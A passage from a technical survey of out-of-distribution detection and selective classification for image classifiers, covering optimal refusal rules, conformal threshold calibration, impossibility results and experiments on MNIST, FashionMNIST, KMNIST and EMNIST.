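| Cost-based | The cost of each kind of mistake | Average cost | Yes |
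| Bounded TPR-FPR | The smallest share of ID inputs to accept and the largest share of OOD inputs to accept | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | No |
| Bounded precision-recall | The smallest share of ID inputs to accept and the smallest share of accepted inputs that must be ID | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | Yes |

They prove that the best rule in all three models refuses x when r(x) + μ · g(x) exceeds a threshold λ. In the cost-based model, μ is d · π / (1 − π) and λ is c. In the two bounded models, μ and λ depend on the designer's limits and on both distributions, and the rule may have to toss a biased coin for images exactly at the threshold. The best label for an accepted image is always the one with the lowest expected loss, so a designer can train the classifier first and work out the refusal rule afterwards.

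Xia and Bouganis give a related definition. The designer sets T, the minimum share of ID inputs to accept, and the best rule minimises a weighted average of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the missed-OOD rate, with weight α on the latter. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) derives that rule for a slightly more general version of the problem. The rule needs no value for π, and μ = αT / (1 − α). With equal weights and a 90% minimum, μ is 0.9.

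### Why the classifier's own doubt is not enough

A softmax score estimates r(x) and contains no direct information about g(x). A digit classifier divides 100% among ten digits whatever the image shows. An ideal observer with an eleventh class, "not a digit", might judge a picture 98% likely to be foreign and 2% likely to be a 3. If we drop the eleventh class and rescale the rest to add up to 100%, the 2% becomes 100%. The picture then has r = 0, so Chow's rule accepts it. With c = 0.1, the rule refuses a smudged digit that has no chance of being foreign but is 60% likely to be a 4 and 40% likely to be a 9, because its r is 0.4.

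*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no choice of threshold fixes this in general. In its example, an image is equally likely to belong to each of the known classes. With ten digits, each class gets 10% after rescaling, whether the chance that the image is foreign is 1% or 99%. A softmax threshold has to treat the two cases alike, although the best rule may accept one and refuse the other. The paper notes that the largest logit can fail too, because it also contains no information about the OOD source.

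A score that tracked only g(x) would have the opposite fault, because it would accept malformed digits that the classifier is likely to misread. Franc, Prusa and Paplham demonstrate both faults in an artificial example where every probability is known. The inputs are single numbers. Three ID classes form bell curves around −1, 1 and 3, and the foreign inputs form a narrow bell curve around 3, in the middle of a class that the classifier identifies fairly reliably. Each rule had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. No threshold on r(x) alone met both requirements. A threshold on g(x) alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs, and combining r and g reduced that rate to 13.3%. Both g alone and the combination had an AUROC of 0.88, so AUROC did not reflect the difference in error rates.

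With real images nobody knows r or g. Franc and his co-authors substituted the softmax score for r and the distance to nearby training images for g. With MNIST against FashionMNIST, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.956, the distance 0.947 and the combination 0.962. When the classifier accepted 80% of the digits, it misread none of them with the combination and about one in 7,700 with the softmax score. They write that their combined scores beat the other methods on every metric, but ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations inside the network, had a higher AUROC on this pair, 0.985, although it misread about one in 160 accepted digits. Their procedure also needs labelled examples from both sources to choose the combination's extra parameter, μ. A designer who doesn't know what foreign inputs to expect has no such examples.

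### Plug-in estimators

A plug-in estimator puts estimates of r(x) and g(x) into the formula for the best rule. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two that require different data.

Their "black-box" estimator needs only ID data. It uses the softmax score for r(x) and converts an existing OOD score into a stand-in for g(x). They prove that the resulting rule is worse than the best rule by at most the sum of two average errors, each multiplied by a constant. These are the error in the class probabilities and the error in the density ratio (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), both averaged over an equal mixture of ID and OOD images. The limit is therefore reassuring only if the stand-in is close to the true ratio, which cannot be checked with ID data alone.

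The "loss-based" estimator also uses a "wild" sample, an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs such as a classifier would meet in use. Suppose 90% of the wild images are digits. A network learns to tell wild images from digits, and its output yields an estimate of w(x), the density of x in the wild sample divided by its density among digits. Because the wild sample is a mixture:

w(x) = 0.9 + 0.1 · g(x)

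An image that the foreign source could not have produced has g(x) = 0, so w(x) is 0.9. We can therefore find the 90% by averaging w over such images, without knowing it beforehand. Rearranging gives g(x) = (w(x) − 0.9) / 0.1. An image with w = 1.7 has g = 8, just above the 7.9 needed for a refusal in the earlier example with 1% foreign inputs.

This works only if the images in that set could not have come from the foreign source. Shoes and digits probably meet this condition. If every foreign image could also have come from the ID source, the average of w over ID images would be 1 whatever the mixture, and the formula for g would divide by zero.

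Narasimhan and colleagues tested both estimators on networks trained on CIFAR-100. They measured the combined penalty for errors and missed OOD images, averaged over different refusal rates, so lower is better. When the wild sample and the test used the same OOD dataset, the loss-based estimator had the lowest penalty on five of seven datasets. It did worse when the two differed. With a general collection of photographs in the wild sample and SVHN house numbers as the test, its penalty was 0.289, compared with 0.223 for a black-box estimator and 0.318 for the softmax score. On pictures of textures, one black-box estimator had a penalty of 0.461, compared with 0.350 for the softmax score, so a poor estimate of g can be worse than leaving g out.

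### Calibrating on ID data alone

Setting a threshold for a target false refusal rate is much easier, because it doesn't require g or even a good score. The standard method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. Take n ID images that played no part in training, compute their uncertainty scores and sort them from lowest to highest. For a target false refusal rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

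k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 999 and α = 5%, k is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the classifier refuses any image that scores above the 950th.

The 999 sorted scores leave 1,000 gaps where a new score can fall, counting the spaces below the lowest and above the highest. If the new image is a digit from the same source, each gap is equally likely. Fifty gaps lie above the 950th score, so the chance of a false refusal is 50 / 1,000, or 5%. Tied scores can only lower this chance. The method needs at least 19 images for a 5% target, because with 18 the formula sets the threshold at the 19th score, which does not exist.

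The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 999 calibration scores and the new one would have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. It may fail if the new digits come from different writers or a different scanner, and it fails if the calibration scores come from training images, because the network has already adapted to them. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues therefore base the guarantees in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (2021) on held-out images. But for their main comparison with other detectors, they set the threshold another way and estimated the score distributions from training images alone, which their guarantees don't cover. They report similar detection results for a valid version with held-out images.

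Haroush and colleagues also show that the guarantee weakens if the classifier compares each image only with calibration images of its predicted class. A 4 misread as a 9, for example, is compared only with 9s. They prove that the false refusal rate is then at most α times the classifier's accuracy, plus its error rate. For a classifier with 98% accuracy and a 5% target, the limit is 6.9%. Refusing only images that look unusual for every class restores the 5% limit.

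The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, and a designer has only one. If its digits happen to be unusually easy, the threshold will be too low and the classifier will keep refusing too many images. For continuous scores, the false refusal rate across random calibration sets follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − k and k, which are 50 and 950 here, giving a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

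| Calibration images | Rank of the threshold | Average false refusal rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95 | 5% | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 5% | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 9,500 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Slightly under half of all calibration sets of 999 images give a false refusal rate above 5%. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) consider a guarantee on the average rate too weak, so they use the beta distribution to choose a stricter threshold. To allow at most a 10% chance that the false refusal rate exceeds 5%, their method selects the 959th score instead of the 950th. This lowers the average false refusal rate to 4.1%, but the classifier misses at least as many OOD inputs.

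Calibration does not make the score better at separating digits from foreign images. A score made of random numbers could also be calibrated, and it would refuse 5% of digits and 5% of shoes.

### Why the missed-OOD rate has no such guarantee

At the calibrated threshold, the classifier accepts some pictures that aren't digits. Suppose an OOD source sends the same one of these pictures every time. The classifier labels everything from this source, so its missed-OOD rate is 100%. Its false refusal rate stays the same, because the digits and the threshold haven't changed.

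If an OOD source produces the accepted picture with probability m and otherwise produces a picture that the classifier refuses, the missed-OOD rate is m, which can be any number from 0 to 1. A false refusal rate of 5% is therefore compatible with every possible missed-OOD rate, and no method that uses only ID data can guarantee a missed-OOD rate below 100% for all OOD sources.

The proof requires the accepted region A to contain at least one image that isn't a digit. Otherwise, the detector would accept only digits, and the confidence of Hendrycks and Gimpel's network on random noise suggests that real detectors are far from this. Adding more scores doesn't avoid the result, since any rule for accepting and refusing images has an accepted region.

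*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends an older result about detectors that use a single score. Many different digits share the same score, so one can construct a new source with, say, more thin digits and fewer thick ones at each score level while keeping the overall distribution of scores the same. A detector with a 5% false refusal rate will also refuse exactly 5% of inputs from this source, and so miss 95%. The new source still contains only digits, which few people would want a digit classifier to refuse, so the result is less concerning than it may seem. But it does prove that for almost any score, the inputs can change in some way that leaves the distribution of scores the same.

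Learning theorists have reached similar conclusions by asking whether an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best rule, with high probability, given enough training data. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained only on ID data can guarantee this for every ID and OOD distribution, except in the trivial case where it has no choice between different refusal rules. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several similar impossibility theorems and give conditions under which learning is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. They show that some of the negative answers become positive under a weaker requirement, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case.

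*A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) considers a test that examines m inputs from the same source together. As m grows, such a test can reliably detect a source that is far enough from the ID data, but no test can do so if the distance between the source and the ID data shrinks faster than 1/√m.

These worst-case results mean that good detection on one dataset doesn't guarantee good detection on another, though they don't imply that detectors will do badly on shoes or hiragana. Reehorst and Schniter measured detection at a 5% false refusal rate for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their method with the best average refused 99.3% of SVHN house numbers but only 54.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-100.

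### What recent methods guarantee

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 guarantee a limit on false refusals. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a generative model that converts images into random noise and back. Familiar images should turn into ordinary noise, so their detector refuses an image if the noise values have an unusual distribution or are correlated. They use half of the calibration images to put these two tests on a common scale and the other half to set the threshold. The guarantee assumes that the calibration images are independent draws from the ID source. It holds even if the generative model is inaccurate, although the detector then misses more OOD inputs.

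Their formal limit is loose, however. With n calibration images and a failure probability of δ, the false refusal rate is at most

α + 4√(log(4/δ) / n) + √(log(2/δ) / n).

With δ = 5% and the 5,000 images in the CIFAR-10 validation set, the extra terms add 14.6 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only a rate below 19.6%. Reducing this margin to one point would take about a million images. In the experiments, the actual rate stayed close to the target. The rank rule would give a tighter guarantee on average if the designer applied it to the second half of the images.

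Bomatter and colleagues state that controlling the missed-OOD rate is impossible without assumptions about how the OOD source relates to the ID source. They derive a formula for this rate under one such assumption, that OOD images turn into noise with the wrong variance, but the ID data don't show whether a real OOD dataset behaves this way.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, train a network with artificial outliers and use calibration images to decide how far these should lie from the real data. This breaks exchangeability because the calibration images influence the network, so they reserve a separate set for the final threshold. They also warn that controlling false refusals often means missing foreign inputs that don't look strange enough. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies conformal calibration to language models that screen for phishing,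 using legitimate examples as the calibration data. It points out that calibration doesn't change the order of the scores. If many inputs have the same score, no threshold can separate them.

Calibration sets may contain foreign images. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why this usually makes the standard method refuse too rarely. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration images are shoes, and all of them score higher than any digit. The 950th score is then the 950th of only 979 digit scores, and the false refusal rate falls from 5% to about 3.1%. The guarantee still holds, but the higher threshold lets more shoes through. If the 20 shoes had the lowest scores instead, the false refusal rate would rise only to 5.1%.

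A limit on the false refusal rate also does little to limit the share of refusals that are mistakes, since most refusals can be wrong when foreign inputs are rare. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of refusals in a batch that are really ID. They pair every test input with a held-out ID input and count how often each one looks more suspicious than the other. If, at some threshold, the test input looks more suspicious in 60 pairs and the ID input does in 5, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 5) / 60, or 10%. The method can also give more weight to places or times where outliers are common.

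This guarantee requires as many spare ID inputs as there are test inputs. It also assumes that swapping an ID test input with its partner leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged, which is a weaker condition than full exchangeability. The guarantee still doesn't limit the missed-OOD rate. A detector that refuses nothing misses every OOD input but meets the target, because its false discovery rate is zero by definition.

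## Experiments on dataset pairs: MNIST, FashionMNIST, KMNIST and EMNIST

No calculation on digits alone can limit the share of foreign images that a digit classifier will accept, so researchers measure that share on other datasets. The usual test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the training images of one dataset, such as MNIST.
2. Compute an uncertainty score for that dataset's test images.
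3. Compute the same score for images from a second dataset, such as KMNIST, without training the network any further.
4. Compare the two lists of scores, usually by AUROC and sometimes also by an error rate at one threshold.

A typical paper tests several scores on the same network and images, so the scores can be compared fairly. Figures from different papers are much harder to compare, because the network, the amount of training data, the number of test images and the preparation of the images usually differ.

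### A small gap in AUROC and a large one in missed images

In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) trained a Bayesian version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, which slides filters over the image. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so one can sample many slightly different networks from it. Raina trained it on 80% of the MNIST training images and validated it on the rest, where its accuracy was 98.5%. In each test, Raina compared 5,000 digits with 5,000 images from an unseen dataset, using scores computed from 500 sampled networks.

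The first figure in each table cell is the AUROC, and the second is the missed-OOD rate at the threshold where the classifier refuses 5% of digits.

| Unseen dataset | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 95.81%, 28.58% | 98.77%, 5.96% | 98.14%, 8.74% |
| KMNIST | 97.32%, 14.98% | 97.29%, 15.58% | 97.80%, 11.72% |
| Omniglot | 96.00%, 18.54% | 99.82%, 0.50% | 99.39%, 1.30% |
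| notMNIST | 95.41%, 24.76% | 96.00%, 22.08% | 95.89%, 22.44% |

On FashionMNIST, the AUROCs of mutual information and predictive entropy are only three points apart, but at the 5% threshold, mutual information missed 1,429 of the 5,000 clothing images, while predictive entropy missed 298.

Both comparisons are correct, because one minus the AUROC is the missed-OOD rate averaged over all false refusal rates from 0 to 100%:

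1 − AUROC = ∫₀¹ M dF

This average is 4.19% for mutual information and 1.23% for predictive entropy, a ratio of more than three to one that is easy to overlook when both AUROCs are close to 100%. The average also gives only a twentieth of its weight to false refusal rates below 5%, where many designers would want to operate. Mutual information missed at least 28.58% of the clothing throughout that range, which contributes at least 1.43 of its 4.19 percentage points. The remaining 95% of the range contributes at most 2.76 points, so above a 5% false refusal rate it missed no more than about 2.9% on average. Raina suggests that mutual information has a long-tailed distribution, which hurts it at extreme thresholds.

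On KMNIST, mutual information missed 749 of the 5,000 images and predictive entropy missed 779. With this many images, a rate near 15% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the 0.6-point difference is too small to establish which score is better. The choice of score also affects which dataset looks hardest. FashionMNIST had the highest missed-OOD rate of the four under mutual information, but the second lowest under predictive entropy.

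Mutual information may have done poorly here because it isolates epistemic uncertainty, leaving out uncertainty that all the sampled networks share. Including that shared uncertainty does little harm on MNIST, where most digits are clear, though Raina notes that it can hurt when the training data include ambiguous digits.

Logit disagreement, Raina's own proposal, measures how much the networks differ before softmax. It takes the logit of the predicted class from each network, replaces any negative value with a tiny positive one, and divides by the total so that the values add up to one. The score is 1 / Σ wₙ², where w₁ to w_N are the resulting values, and the classifier refuses inputs with low scores. For example, three networks with logits of 10, 10 and 10 score 3, the maximum, while logits of 10, 2 and 1 score about 1.6. This score beat mutual information on all four datasets but beat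 predictive entropy only on KMNIST.

### Fewer training digits

Raina and Schmah tested on the same four unseen datasets after training on only 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits. They compared five scores from a Bayesian LeNet-5 with four from an ordinary one. Three of the nine scores appear here. Softmax entropy comes from the ordinary network, and the other two come from the Bayesian one. All figures are AUROCs.

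| Unseen dataset | Training digits | Softmax entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 500 | 52.4% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 1,000 | 68.0% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 5,000 | 79.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| KMNIST | 500 | 66.2% | 86.1% | 75.3% |
| KMNIST | 1,000 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| KMNIST | 5,000 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

With 500 training digits, the ordinary network's entropy separated digits from clothing little better than chance. All three scores improved with more data. At 500 digits, the Bayesian network also classified more accurately (92.6% versus 84.2%), which may partly explain its better detection. This explanation is less likely at 5,000 digits, where the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0% but the AUROCs on FashionMNIST still differed by 15 points.

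Some scores did far worse than chance. With 500 training digits, the ordinary network's largest logit had an AUROC of 5.6% on Omniglot, which means it was nearly always higher for Omniglot characters than for digits. When Raina and Schmah averaged the logits over the Bayesian network's 500 samples and took the largest average, the AUROC was 99.9%. With 5,000 digits, that score also reached 98.2% on FashionMNIST, four points above predictive entropy, but it was slightly worse than predictive entropy on KMNIST.

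The threshold-based error rates in these two papers measure different kinds of error. For predictive entropy on FashionMNIST, Raina and Schmah report an FPR95 of 21.4% with 5,000 training digits, which is a false refusal rate, while Raina reports a missed-OOD rate of 5.96%. The AUROCs of 94.2% and 98.8% are the same measure, but the networks differed in their priors (the distributions assumed for the weights before training) and in their amount of training data.

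### FashionMNIST against KMNIST: 0.72 or 0.97

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports much weaker detection. The study trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on 50,000 FashionMNIST images, sampled 50 networks for each test image, and repeated the experiment five times. The AUROC against KMNIST was 0.665 for one minus the largest softmax probability and 0.724 for mutual information.

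The paper's new score had the highest AUROC, 0.735. It divides the variance of each class's probability across the sampled networks by twice the average probability, then sums the results over all classes. The sum approximates mutual information. The division matters because the probability of an unlikely class can't vary much in absolute terms, even if the networks disagree strongly about it. Without the division, the summed variance had an AUROC of 0.710. Using a single class's term as the score did worse, with AUROCs from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags.

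The separation looked much better when measured by average scores. Mean mutual information was 5.9 times as high for KMNIST images as for clothing images, yet the clothing image scored higher in more than a quarter of random pairs. A minority of very high scores can raise an average without changing the ranking of most images.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, had already tested two of these scores on the same pair in the same direction. They used an ensemble of five convolutional networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and got AUROCs of 0.969 for mutual information and 0.959 for summed variance.

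| Score, FashionMNIST against KMNIST | Fully connected Bayesian network | Ensemble of five convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.724 ± 0.009 | 0.969 ± 0.004 |
| Summed variance | 0.710 ± 0.010 | 0.959 ± 0.005 |

The margins are standard deviations over five runs, so chance can't account for a gap of about 0.25. The choice of score can't explain it either, since both studies used both scores and found only a small difference between them. The cause must be the networks, their training or the preparation of the images, but the two studies differ in all three. The ensemble may not be the main cause. When *Not Just How Much, But Where* also tried an ensemble on hospital records, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752 with the ensemble and 0.802 with its Bayesian network. Convolution may matter more for pictures, but testing this would require changing only the architecture.

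### Studies that count refusals

A few studies report what share of each dataset the classifier refused or accepted, which is closer to what a user would experience. In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) add a "garbage" class, trained at first on random noise. After each round of training, they run the network in reverse to generate images that it would assign to each class. Early on, these images look like nonsense, so they go into the garbage class for the next round. The network gradually learns to assign only images that look like digits to the digit classes, without needing an outside collection of outliers.

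The network trained on MNIST sent 89.5% of FashionMNIST images to the garbage class, and the one trained on FashionMNIST sent 90.2% of MNIST images there. Suhail and colleagues don't report a false refusal rate, but their classification accuracies put an upper bound on it. A refused digit can't count as correctly classified, so an accuracy of 98.1% on MNIST means the network refused at most 1.9% of digits. For FashionMNIST, where the accuracy was 92.3%, the bound is 7.7%. The two networks therefore have similar missed-OOD rates but may have quite different false refusal rates.

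They also write that the least confidently classified ID image had higher confidence than any misclassified OOD image, which suggests "a clear threshold". If so, a confidence threshold could catch every OOD image that the garbage class missed, without refusing any ID images. This would be remarkable, since test sets usually contain some malformed digits that a network classifies with little confidence. The paper gives no confidence values or refusal rates at such a threshold, so the claim deserves little weight.

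In an older study, *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (2019), Feng, Sondhi and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the digits 0 to 8. They set a threshold in advance, refusing any image whose prediction had an entropy above 0.3 nats. That is roughly the entropy of a prediction that gives one digit 95% and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining eight. They then measured how often the classifier accepted familiar digits, the unseen digit 9, FashionMNIST images and random noise, averaging over 20 runs.

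| Share of images accepted | One network | Five networks | One network, with penalty | Five networks, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 8 | 89.3% | 87.4% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Digit 9 | 23.5% | 14.7% | 28.4% | 13.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 37.8% | 15.4% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Random noise | 61.9% | 27.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The single network accepted most of the noise, over a third of the clothing and under a quarter of the 9s. This is the opposite of the usual expectation, that images less like the training data are easier to detect. A 9 probably produces high entropy because it looks partly like a 4 and partly like a 7, whereas noise can fall deep inside the region of one class, where entropy is low.

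Averaging five networks reduced all three kinds of mistaken acceptance. Part of the reduction comes from stricter refusal in general, since the false refusal rate also rose, from 10.7% to 12.6% at the same threshold. Averaging tends to raise entropy, so a threshold suited to one network usually refuses more images when applied to the average of several. But the two-point rise in false refusals is small compared with the 22-point fall in accepted clothing images.

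The "with penalty" columns show Feng and colleagues' method, which penalises the network during training for accepting points spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. Such points resemble noise, so the method predictably refuses nearly all noise. Its effect on clothing is more informative, because the penalty involved no clothing images. Feng and colleagues also tried adding a separate outlier detector to the ordinary entropy rule. For a single network, this cut the accepted noise to zero but the accepted clothing only to 27.4%, and left the result for nines almost unchanged. A detector's success on noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat pictures of real objects.

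### Distance to class centres, and the rejection curve

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, tested FashionMNIST against MNIST, a pair they chose because earlier work had found it difficult. Their method, DUQ, replaces softmax with a measure of closeness to each class. The network turns an image x into a feature list f(x), multiplies it by a separate matrix W_c for each class c, and compares the result with a class centre e_c:

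K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here n is the length of e_c, and σ controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. The classifier chooses the class with the largest K_c and refuses the image if that value is too low. Each K_c lies between 0 and 1, but unlike softmax probabilities, the values don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low when an image is far from every class.

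Training moves each image closer to the centre of its own class and further from the other centres, but this doesn't ensure that an image from another dataset will be far from all of them. The network could ignore whatever distinguishes a digit from a shirt and place both at the same point, which the authors call "feature collapse". To discourage this, they add a penalty that keeps the outputs from changing too little, or too much, when the input changes. They acknowledge that their argument for why this works is speculative.

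DUQ had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary softmax network of similar architecture and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. Most of the improvement on this pair came from the distance measure, since DUQ without the penalty already reached 0.948. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using notMNIST as a third dataset. They also quote 0.994 for a method based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves and take more computation to train.

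The same paper contains a rejection curve, which measures classification and detection together. The classifier receives a mixture of the FashionMNIST and MNIST test sets and refuses a growing share of the most uncertain images. The curve plots its accuracy on the rest, with every accepted digit counted as an error. With 10,000 images from each dataset and no refusals, even a perfect clothing classifier labels only half the mixture correctly. If it then refuses 5,000 digits, its accuracy rises to 10,000 out of 15,000, or 67%, and after refusing all the digits it reaches 100%.

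The ensemble classified clothing more accurately than DUQ (93.6% compared with 92.4%), so it started slightly ahead on the mixture, at about 46.8% compared with 46.2%. DUQ did better overall because it refused more of the digits early on. Refusing clothing that the model would have mislabeled raises the rejection curve, though AUROC counts it as a mistake. But the curve's height also depends on the mixture. The paper's curve for CIFAR-10 and SVHN can't start above about 28%, because the SVHN test set has about 26,000 images and CIFAR-10's has only 10,000.

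Other ensembles of five networks have produced different results on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Van Amersfoort and colleagues quote an earlier result of 0.839 and attribute the difference from their own 0.861 to architecture. Sale and colleagues obtained 0.895, but they used a different score, mutual information, as well as different networks.

### Preprocessing can give the answer away

All four datasets use the same image format, but the pixel values still go through several steps before reaching the network. The first is usually to subtract the mean brightness of the training images and divide by the standard deviation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the commonly used mean and standard deviation are 0.286 and 0.353 for FashionMNIST, and 0.131 and 0.308 for MNIST.

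Suppose an evaluator trains a network on FashionMNIST but normalises each test set with its own mean and standard deviation. A black background pixel becomes −0.81 in a FashionMNIST image and −0.42 in an MNIST image. A detector could then tell most of the images apart by the value of an empty corner pixel, without learning anything about clothing or digits. Normalising both sets with the FashionMNIST mean and standard deviation gives every black pixel the same value.

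A similar problem can occur inside the network. During training, a batch normalisation layer rescales the network's internal values using averages from the current batch of images. If it still does this during testing, the unusual averages of a batch made up entirely of digits affect every image in it. In practice, foreign images would rarely arrive in batches of their own. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore used averages stored from training, and normalised MNIST with the FashionMNIST values. They warn that skipping either precaution makes the problem "artificially simple".

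Feng and colleagues used a more drastic transformation. They reduced each image to 300 numbers that captured over 99% of the variation among digits, then rescaled these numbers so that all varied equally. The rescaling magnifies features that hardly differ between digits. Noise may vary a lot in those features and so reach the network as an unusually large input. Large inputs tend to produce large logits and hence low entropy, which may help explain why the single network accepted so much noise. This is a guess, because they did not run the experiment without rescaling.

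Suhail and colleagues also tested their MNIST network on colour photographs. It refused 80.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.5% of FashionMNIST images, although photographs are supposed to be the easier case. They don't describe how they converted the photographs to the network's input size and colour format, so it isn't clear whether the photographs or the conversion caused this result.

### Swapping the two datasets

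Testing an MNIST classifier on FashionMNIST uses the same two datasets as testing a FashionMNIST classifier on MNIST, but the classifiers are trained for different tasks. There is no reason to expect features useful for telling digits apart to be as good for detecting images from an unseen dataset as features useful for telling shirts from coats.

*A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* tested the same two architectures on every pair in both directions, using 10,000 images from the unseen dataset each time, so its results can be compared directly. One architecture was fully connected with a single hidden layer, the other began with two convolutional layers, and both trained for only five passes over the data. The paper's own score is the distance between the spike counts of the units in the last hidden layer and typical patterns for the predicted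 class.

Each cell in the next table contains two AUROCs. The first is for training on the dataset named first and testing against the other, and the second is for the reverse.

| Datasets | Softmax, fully connected | Softmax, convolutional | Spike counts, fully connected | Spike counts, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 74.0%, 86.8% | 93.8%, 71.6% | 91.2%, 92.6% | 95.2%, 98.0% |
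| MNIST, KMNIST | 80.8%, 84.3% | 92.2%, 89.1% | 94.9%, 61.9% | 98.0%, 92.3% |
| MNIST, EMNIST Letters | 81.4%, 78.2% | 86.2%, 79.5% | 88.1%, 69.1% | 91.3%, 78.7% |
| FashionMNIST, KMNIST | 78.8%, 76.7% | 78.3%, 83.0% | 84.6%, 75.0% | 97.1%, 71.0% |
| FashionMNIST, EMNIST Letters | 81.4%, 71.3% | 71.9%, 88.5% | 92.8%, 86.3% | 97.1%, 87.2% |
| KMNIST, EMNIST Letters | 84.2%, 76.4% | 89.3%, 85.5% | 78.3%, 86.3% | 90.4%, 92.8% |

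Swapping the training and unseen datasets often changes the result substantially. With spike counts and the convolutional network, training on FashionMNIST and testing against KMNIST gave 97.1%, while the reverse gave 71.0%. Which direction is harder usually depends on the network and the score. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the softmax score did better after training on FashionMNIST with the fully connected network, but much better after training on MNIST with the convolutional one. The paper doesn't report how results varied over repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

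For MNIST and EMNIST Letters, detecting digits with a letter classifier was harder than detecting letters with a digit classifier in all four columns. No other pair had the same harder direction in every column. This makes sense because a letter classifier has a plausible class for many digits, such as O for 0, I for 1, Z for 2 and S for 5, while letters such as M, K and W don't resemble any digit as closely.

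The study also tested the energy score and ODIN, a version of the softmax score with an adjustable temperature. For each test pair, it reported the result at the best of several temperatures, which gave both scores an advantage they would not have in real use. Even so, with the fully connected network trained on digits, the energy score had an AUROC of 39.5% on FashionMNIST, which is worse than chance. With the same architecture trained on clothing, its AUROC on MNIST was 97.3%.

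### Whether a pair is easy or hard

Each dataset pair in this section has produced both good and poor results. The experiments therefore only loosely support describing pairs as easy or hard, as researchers often do, as if difficulty depended on the images alone. The next table lists the lowest and highest AUROCs from the studies above for five of the pairs.

| ID dataset against OOD dataset | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
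|---|---|---|
| MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.395 (energy, fully connected spiking network) | 0.988 (predictive entropy, Bayesian LeNet-5) |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 0.606 (energy, fully connected spiking network) | 0.980 (spike counts, convolutional spiking network) |
| MNIST against EMNIST Letters | 0.656 (energy, fully connected spiking network) | 0.913 (spike counts, convolutional spiking network) |
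| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.716 (softmax, convolutional spiking network) | 0.994 (generative model) |
| FashionMNIST against KMNIST | 0.537 (ankle-boot term alone, fully connected Bayesian network) | 0.971 (spike counts, convolutional spiking network) |

The spread within each row is far larger than the differences between the best results of most rows. Test sample size explains very little of this spread, because an error rate near 15% has a standard error of 0.5 points with 5,000 foreign images and 0.36 with 10,000, while the AUROCs in a row differ by 26 points or more. The number of training images matters much more, as the experiments with 500 and 5,000 digits showed. Architecture, score and training method change together in most comparisons between papers, so the table can't separate their effects.

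Comparisons within one study are safer, and they suggest that a digit classifier has more difficulty detecting handwritten letters as out-of-distribution than clothing or hiragana. In three of the four columns of the spiking-network table, EMNIST Letters had the lowest AUROC of the three unseen datasets after training on MNIST. The exception was the softmax score in the fully connected network, where letters were the easiest to detect.

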